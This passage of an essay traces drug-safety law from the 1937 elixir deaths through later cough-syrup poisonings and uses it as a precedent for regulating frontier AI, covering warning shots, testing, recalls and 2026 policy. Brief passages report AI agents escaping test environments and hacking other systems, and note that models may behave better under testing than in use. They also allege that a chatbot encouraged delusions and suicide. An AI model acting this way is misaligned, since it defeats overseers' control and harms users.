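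In 2022, at least 66 children died in the Gambia after taking contaminated syrups. Indonesia and Uzbekistan then reported another 268 deaths, according to a news report reposted by SIHFW Library (2025). Indonesian courts jailed four officials of one manufacturer for two years each. The Gambian syrup came from Maiden Pharmaceuticals in India, and the Uzbek syrup from another Indian firm, Marion Biotech. Reuters reported that Marion had bought industrial-grade propylene glycol, another common solvent, from a trader with no licence to sell pharmaceutical ingredients, and had not tested it. Two laboratories working for the WHO found the poison in Maiden's syrup, but Indian authorities did not. India later looked into an allegation that a state regulator had taken a bribe to switch the samples. Maiden's founder has denied wrongdoing.

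India responded by requiring, from June 2023, that a government-approved laboratory test cough syrup before export. The rule did not cover syrup sold within India, and in autumn 2025 a syrup called Coldrif killed children in the state of Madhya Pradesh. Counts of the deaths range from at least 20 to at least 24. In *Killer cough syrups, zero accountability*, Goyal and Raju (2026) examined three companies linked to earlier deaths, including Maiden and Marion, and found that none had faced consequences in India and that their businesses were unaffected. That finding is slightly too strong for Marion, which a government-linked export body suspended.

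India restricted the sale of cough syrups on June 16, 2026, after the arrest of a drug company's owner over the 2025 deaths. Deccan Chronicle's *Cough Syrups To Be Available Only With Doctor's Prescription* (2026) describes a prescription requirement, while Ensegundos.do's *Los jarabes para la tos que han matado 20 niños* (2026) describes a limit to licensed pharmacies. Either rule governs who may buy or sell a syrup, but a prescription does not make a contaminated syrup less poisonous, and doctors had also prescribed Massengill's elixir.

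Aronson notes in *When I use a word . . . Medicines regulation* that these poisonings continue even though countries around the world now have regulatory systems like the American one. A law copied from the 1938 Act does little without laboratories, inspectors and prosecutors, which cost money every year, even long after news coverage of the disaster ends.

### Laws that did not wait

*History of Federal Regulation* describes "the shocking event that unleashes new governmental powers" as a common pattern in federal drug control. Examples are easy to find, but other laws fit the pattern badly.

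| Law | What came before it | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| Biologics Control Act, US, 1902 | Contaminated vaccines and antitoxins killed several children in 1901 | Premarket approval of vaccines and similar products |
| The 1906 Act, US | Trade rivalries, a campaign by officials, and press exposés | Accurate labels and standard strength |
| Air Commerce Act, US, 1926 | Aviation companies asked for federal rules | Licences for pilots and certificates for aircraft |
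| Norwegian drug law, 1928 | A "flood" of useless medicines | Premarket approval |
| Swedish drug ordinance, 1934 | The same complaint | Premarket approval |
| The 1938 Act, US | The elixir deaths, with a bill pending | Premarket notification |
| Food additives law, US, 1958 | No disaster named in *History of Federal Regulation* | Premarket approval |
| 1962 amendments, US | Thalidomide, mostly abroad, with a bill pending | Premarket approval and proof of effectiveness |
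| Medical Device Amendments, US, 1976 | A faulty contraceptive device, the Dalkon Shield | Premarket approval for the riskiest devices |

The 1902 law is the clearest case of regulation following deaths. With it, Congress required premarket approval for vaccines 36 years before it accepted a weaker requirement for ordinary drugs.

The 1906 Act fits the pattern less well. *History of Federal Regulation* lists it among the laws that a tragedy made possible, but the shocks it describes are Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* and a group of volunteers who ate preservatives for a government chemist. Law and Libecap (2006), in *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform*, found little evidence of widespread poisoning from the new processed foods. They attribute the Act to a mixture of producers who wanted to hurt their rivals, officials who wanted wider powers, reformers who wanted honest labels,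 and journalists whose articles decided the timing. Some earlier food laws more clearly served producers. In 1886 Congress taxed margarine at two cents a pound and charged its makers $600 a year, which benefited dairy farmers.

Aviation companies backed the Air Commerce Act because they thought few people would fly until the government enforced safety standards. Aircraft were already crashing regularly, so the Act is an example of an industry asking for regulation, not of a law passed before anyone had died.

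Norway and Sweden are much stronger counterexamples, because they adopted premarket approval for drugs in general. Norway's 1928 law barred the sale of a manufactured medicine until the authorities had examined its composition, purity, price, label and advertising and found it "medically justified". Hobæk and Lie (2019), in *Less Is More*, searched the official archives and found that the drafters wanted to protect doctors and pharmacists from a "flood of bogus drugs". The drafters met very little opposition. Hobæk and Lie treat the absence of a safety disaster as what distinguishes Norway from the United States.

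Sweden's ordinance is dated June 15, 1934, although Hobæk and Lie give 1935, perhaps the year it took effect. Goldberg and Lindgren (1961), two professors who advised the Swedish health board, attribute it to a market full of patent medicines of "extremely doubtful value". They mention no disaster either, but the evidence for Sweden is weaker because their paper is a short account of how the system worked, not a history of its origins.

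Sources disagree about whether the Norwegian law required proof of safety from the start. *Whatever happened to the Norwegian Medical Need Clause?* states that it did. Hobæk and Lie, whose archival work makes them the better guide, say that safety and side effects were not among the explicit criteria at first and were introduced gradually. In October 1938, The Spectator (1938) reported that a maker had to send the Norwegian board a sample and an analysis, and could not sell an injurious product. Such a system would very likely have blocked the elixir, even though its founders were mainly worried about quacks and waste.

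Such a law was also easier to pass in Norway, where the state decided who could open a pharmacy and there were no large pharmacy chains to object. Cavers thought Congress would never have accepted licensing, and American officials who looked to the Nordic laws in 1937 and 1938 for a way to require proof of effectiveness failed to get that requirement. So regulation does not always wait for deaths, but deaths may be what it takes to overcome a large, organized industry.

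### Counting only the laws that followed disasters

Most lists of this kind start from famous laws and look backwards for a tragedy. They leave out laws passed without a tragedy, such as Norway's, which have to be counted to find out whether laws need disasters. They also leave out tragedies that led to no law, such as the ginger paralysis of 1930, so they can't show whether disasters usually produce laws.

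Looking backwards also turns up coincidences. Suppose shocking product accidents happen at random, on average once every two years. The chance of at least one in any two-year period is then 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63%. Nearly two thirds of safety laws would therefore follow a disaster in the previous two years even if disasters had no effect on Congress. The evidence for the elixir's influence goes beyond timing, because the deaths changed the text of the bill.

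In the United States, Congress required premarket approval for pesticide residues in 1954, food additives in 1958, color additives in 1960 and animal drugs in 1968. *History of Federal Regulation* mentions no disaster behind any of these laws, but its entries are only a sentence or two long and may omit triggers. By then, though, Congress had the 1938 Act as a model. Benamouzig and Carpenter, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, attribute drug approval to scientific change and a demand for information about products, as well as to political pressure from critical episodes. On that view, a disaster can matter for decades by creating a model that later laws extend without further deaths to prompt them.

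### Whether such laws go too far

Critics also complain that frightened legislators overshoot when they make laws after disasters. A January 2026 paper, *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise*, calls the rules of 1938 and 1962 "crisis-driven regulatory panic" and blames them for tying drug development to animal tests that often mislead. It notes that thalidomide does not cause birth defects in rats and mice. The warning is fair for thalidomide, but it is a poor criticism of the 1938 law because the elixir killed Geiling's rats just as it had killed the patients.

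The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case against the 1962 amendments in his 1973 paper *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. He used the pattern of drug introductions before 1962 to estimate how many new drugs would have appeared without the amendments, and found that fewer than half that many did. He saw little sign that the share of ineffective drugs had fallen. He concluded that patients lost far more by going without new drugs than they saved by not buying ineffective ones.

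His estimate depends on the old pattern continuing, which it might not have done even without the amendments. Thalidomide could have made companies and doctors more cautious without any new law, and the easier discoveries may have been running out. To separate these effects, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas compared the United States in 1978 with Britain, which had not passed the same law. They found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. That suggests the amendments slowed innovation, but by less than the American figures alone imply. LIMSWiki's *Regulation of therapeutic goods* says instead that stricter testing led to more innovation in the 1960s, but this unsupported claim is much weaker evidence than these studies.

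Peltzman's critics can also point to disasters that stricter trials and reviews may have prevented, though these are hard to count. *History of Federal Regulation* reasonably responds, at least for thalidomide, that the old law had already kept the drug off the market and that nothing about the case called for proof that drugs work. But the effectiveness rule came out of hearings that began in 1959, before Merrell had applied to sell the drug, so it was hardly a product of panic. The parts that Congress added because of thalidomide were mainly the controls on trials, and these addressed a real failure, since Merrell's trial had injured about ten American babies.

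## The case as a precedent in the debate on AI

Most writers who bring the elixir into the debate on AI want companies to show evidence of safety before they release frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 essay in the magazine Noema, Javorsky calls the deaths the catalyst for the modern FDA and proposes a similar agency for AI, with the burden of proof on the developer. In *Lessons from the FDA for AI*, a study for the AI Now Institute, Meyers West and Kak (2024) contrast review before sale with the "whack-a-mole approach" they see in AI regulation. They argue that drug companies obey the FDA because they can't sell without its approval, whereas a rich technology firm can treat fines as an ordinary expense. Massengill could have done the same, since its fines came to about $250 per death.

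*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to license frontier AI, opens with Watkins mixing his solution. It suggests that the United States may now be in a period like "the quiet before" he mixed it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) treat the case as an example of a pattern they want to break. They want independent auditors to use confidential information to examine AI companies, and they hope for progress on safety "without catastrophe as a necessary catalyst".

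### Errors in the retelling

Several of these accounts overstate what the 1938 Act did. The Act required only premarket notification for drugs, and premarket approval became mandatory in 1962, but Brundage and colleagues write that approval became mandatory after the elixir. Javorsky credits the creation of the modern FDA with bringing mandatory tests of whether drugs work, which Congress also added in 1962. *Certified Safe* correctly notes that the FDA had only sixty days to stop a drug, but it also lists a power to recall products, which the Act did not grant.

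Other slips concern people and dates. Javorsky calls the elixir "improperly prepared", although Massengill made it as intended. A photo caption in *Certified Safe* credits Frances Kelsey with discovering the poison, while the main text credits an AMA laboratory. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) attributes the 1938 Act to Harvey Wiley and Samuel Hopkins Adams, who had campaigned for the 1906 Act. It also claims that the 1938 Act created the FDA, but the agency already existed and had searched for the elixir in the autumn of 1937. The AI Now Institute correctly traces the agency to 1906.

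The mistake about approval is the one that matters for AI policy, because it makes full licensing and no premarket check look like the only choices. Congress chose a middle option in 1938, premarket notification. It requires less work from a regulator with few staff, but it lets a dangerous product reach the market if nobody reads the file.

### Legislate now, prepare a bill, or wait

Javorsky, *Certified Safe*, and Brundage and colleagues all conclude that governments should act before people die. The elixir deaths show the harm done by waiting, but they can't show that acting early is politically possible. Norway's drug law of 1928 is better evidence for that.

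A more cautious strategy is to have a bill ready to pass after a disaster. The events of 1938 only partly support this. Copeland's bill was already before Congress, so legislators could add the new-drug rule to it, but they did so after the deaths, and the earlier drafts might well have let the elixir reach patients. People who prepare an AI bill now could likewise prepare for the wrong accident. They may still benefit from having a bill that others can amend quickly, and from working out in advance the measures that seem too ambitious to pass today.

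Others would wait until people understand AI's harms better and then regulate those. Lawmakers who act too early can regulate the wrong thing. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 required a person carrying a red flag to walk ahead of self-propelled road vehicles. Parliament wrote it for heavy steam engines and did not exempt light motor cars from its strict limits until 1896.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, offer a milder version of this view. They note that American drug regulation began in 1906 with powers over products already on sale, and that review before sale developed over decades alongside pharmacology and statistics. They suggest that regulators could learn what a stricter system for AI would need from lighter rules, such as registration and reporting. They also acknowledge the main objection, that the worst risks, if they materialize, may create a situation that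 is hard to escape. The elixir case adds another objection, since medical journals had already reported that the solvent was toxic and its danger could have been recognized without further experience.

### Would people recognize a warning shot?

Anyone who expects AI regulation to follow the pattern of 1937 is counting on a warning shot, a limited disaster that alerts people to a larger danger while there is time to act. In *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, Elmore (2025), who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, argues against relying on one. She imagines an AI system that runs hospital equipment and kills several thousand intensive-care patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update, while a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, most people have settled on an explanation or lost interest. She thinks a disaster works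 as a warning only if people already know what such an event would mean, recognize it quickly and can see what to do next.

The elixir deaths began much like this, with scattered cases and several rival explanations. But a laboratory could analyze the elixir, and tests on rats could settle the remaining questions. FDA officials also knew what to do next, because they had been pressing for a new law since 1933. No such campaign was under way when the ginger paralysis broke out in 1930.

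*Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligent AI that could kill everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first. Any disaster that people survived would therefore probably involve a weaker system, and it might suggest the wrong remedy. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, for example, AI companies could argue that they must hurry to build AI that defends against pandemics. The supplement also notes that the world did not ban the riskiest research on viruses after COVID-19, even though experts could not rule out a laboratory leak.

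In this respect the elixir was hardly a warning shot. Its victims died from the kind of harm that section 505 was meant to prevent, and the next untested medicine would probably have done similar harm on a similar scale. Congress could learn from the deaths, terrible as they were, in time to prevent others like them. The catastrophe that worries many AI researchers could be far larger than the accidents before it and quite different in kind.

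A comment under Elmore's post quotes the writer Gwern, who objects that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". If an AI threatens someone and nothing follows, people who were not worried can call it a minor bug, and after a few such incidents everyone is used to it.

Other commenters defended a weaker form of the idea. One pointed to political science research on "critical junctures", when a shock makes policy easier to change for a while. He noted that ChatGPT's release had led to a burst of policymaking, although little of it lasted. *If Anyone Builds It* also accepts that a small AI disaster could lead to strict controls if officials were already prepared to use it. The supplement gives the example of the September 11 attacks, when members of the US government who already wanted to topple Iraq's government used the attacks as their excuse. That precedent is uncomfortable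 because it shows that prepared people can use a disaster to justify something it barely supports. Kefauver's use of thalidomide to pass a rule on effectiveness was a much milder case.

### A cheap test

OncoZine's *A Therapeutic Disaster Results in Better Regulation* makes the common point that a simple animal test would have shown that the elixir was poisonous. AI models can also be tested before release. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government institutes have found safety problems this way, and that the developers then addressed them.

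These tests are much less reassuring when they find nothing. Carpenter and Ezell explain that drug reviewers usually know which harms to look for, such as liver damage, and can estimate from many patients how likely they are. Nobody has a comparable list for frontier AI, let alone the probabilities. In red-teaming, testers try to provoke a model into harmful behavior, but they mostly look for dangers that someone has already imagined. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the regulator of the American mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac likewise ran stress tests that did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better in tests than in use, which was not a problem when Geiling tested diethylene glycol.

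Massengill's recipe was also fixed, so one test would have covered all 240 gallons. AI developers keep changing their models, and customers can retrain them or connect them to new tools. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model* adds that regulators can measure a drug against an agreed outcome, whereas an AI system that works in a controlled setting may fail in ordinary use.

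AI has something like the rat test for dangers that testers already know about, such as help with hacking, but not for dangers that nobody has thought of. Drug testing has similar gaps, since thalidomide does not cause birth defects in rats.

### A quick diagnosis

The AMA's laboratory identified the likely poison within days. When an AI model misbehaves, according to *If Anyone Builds It*, its developer retrains it until the behavior is rare, without working out exactly what went wrong. The supplement contrasts this with NASA, which traced the Apollo 1 fire to its probable causes, including worn insulation on a wire. The contrast is fair, but a regulator doesn't always need a diagnosis, as Kelsey's handling of thalidomide showed. A diagnosis matters more after a disaster, when a company can blame something else.

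Someone also has to notice the harm, and in 1937 the FDA depended on a physician to report it. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, a 2025 paper by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, proposes a reporting system for AI and treats the elixir as one of the origins of such systems. The connection is loose, because the 1938 Act did not require companies to report side effects, a duty Congress added in 1962. Still, the proposal addresses a real weakness in how the FDA learned of harm in 1937.

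Gailmard and colleagues would start by requiring AI developers to report a short list of severe events, such as security breaches and safety-critical failures. Users and other companies could report lesser harms voluntarily. They argue that a long compulsory list would overwhelm officials with trivial reports. They also want protections that encourage people to come forward, and cite a NASA-run scheme that shields pilots from some penalties when they report safety incidents. As an example of fast reporting, they point to the rule that makers of automated driving systems must submit accident data within a day.

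Reports like these can reveal harms that no tester imagined. But they arrive only after something has gone wrong, so they are a poor defense against an accident that would be catastrophic the first time it happened.

### A recall

Some AI models would be easier to recall than the elixir was. A company that runs a model on its own computers can cut off every user at once, without inspectors or telegrams. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy them and nobody can get them all back. Javorsky asks "how do you recall bytes", and thinks that containing an open-source system is nearly impossible. The same problem would arise if someone stole a private model's weights.

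Massengill had made a limited amount of elixir, and each bottle could harm only the people who drank from it. People can copy a published model without limit and use it against others who have never touched it. A check before release therefore matters more for an open model than for a drug, because it is the last chance to keep the model from the public. *Frontier AI Auditing* avoids most of this difficulty by covering only models whose weights stay private.

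### What approval would require

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto, in which the regulator uses the test results to decide whether a company may proceed. A drug regulator can identify a product and its maker, can confirm that the tests took place, and would probably notice an unapproved drug on the market. Doctors and insurers help with this. Even so, enforcement is patchy. One study that Carpenter and Ezell cite looked at the further research companies promised when the FDA approved their drugs in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 commitments.

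Frontier AI meets some of these conditions. Training a leading model takes so much money and computing power that few companies can do it, and they would struggle to hide it. Cheaper methods could change that, and developers might move to countries with weaker rules. Regulators would also have to decide how much a company can alter a model before it counts as a new one.

Drugs and AI also differ in when they can cause harm. An unsold drug on a shelf harms almost nobody, but thieves could steal an AI model before its release. Section 505 applied when a drug crossed a state line, so a similar rule for AI would apply too late to prevent such a theft. *Certified Safe* would therefore require companies to get permission before training any model with more than a set amount of computing, and again before deploying it. Carpenter and Ezell think the conditions for a working approval system may not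 exist yet, though better tests and experience with lighter rules could create them.

### Washington and Brussels in 2026

On May 6, 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration might order a review process for new AI models. He said companies would release the models "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Law, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026).

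The order that President Trump signed on June 2 did much less. Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* that it asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the order gave officials no authority to approve or block a launch. According to Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order told security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and developers could then ask whether an unreleased model qualified for review. In 1938, drug companies had to file, and the initial waiting period in section 505 was 60 days.

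Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department still used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*, an article on the legal site Lawfare. The Brennan Center (2026) describes a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using one of them, Claude Fable 5. On June 26 OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a few government-vetted organizations, as Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded that the voluntary program was really compulsory preapproval.

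The administration did not accept that description. In July its departing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, ruled out formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). Officials finalized the testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". In October Conner still could not determine which models the framework covered or who was allowed to see it. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

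This differs greatly from the 1938 Act, which listed the grounds for refusing a drug, set a deadline, and gave the company a hearing and an appeal. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* presents the order as part of a style of government that relies on broad executive discretion. Axios' *AI+ Government* likewise describes case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of a licensing regime, arbitrary and imposed after the fact. A reader commenting on the article doubted that fear of the model was the real motive, because the administration had been feuding with Anthropic over military use of its AI. The limits on GPT-5.6 are some evidence against this, since they applied to a different company. If the stated reason was the real one, the government acted because of what a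 model could do to computer networks, before anyone had died. That would be a counterexample to the claim that regulation waits for deaths, although the executive branch acted without Congress passing a law.

The European Union provides a second test of the claim. It adopted its AI Act in 2024 without a prior AI disaster with a death toll like the elixir's. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their makers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (The Next Web, August 2026). A developer may still release a model without the Commission's consent, so these powers do not amount to premarket approval.

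The Commission may soon use them. On December 4 Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. According to The Next Web's article *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026), some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover such testing because it exempts research. The Commission's authority could then depend on the definition of research, much as the FDA's depended on the definition of an elixir.

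Deaths allegedly linked to ChatGPT have led to lawsuits. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June (*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Tech Policy Press, October 2026). They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for different age groups and wants to work with the states.

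The states still have to prove their case, and they cannot use animal tests to establish the cause of a suicide. Deaths in separate homes are also harder to recognize as one disaster than six kidney failures in Tulsa. In their suits, the states accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The misbranding charge against Massengill also concerned how a company described its product.
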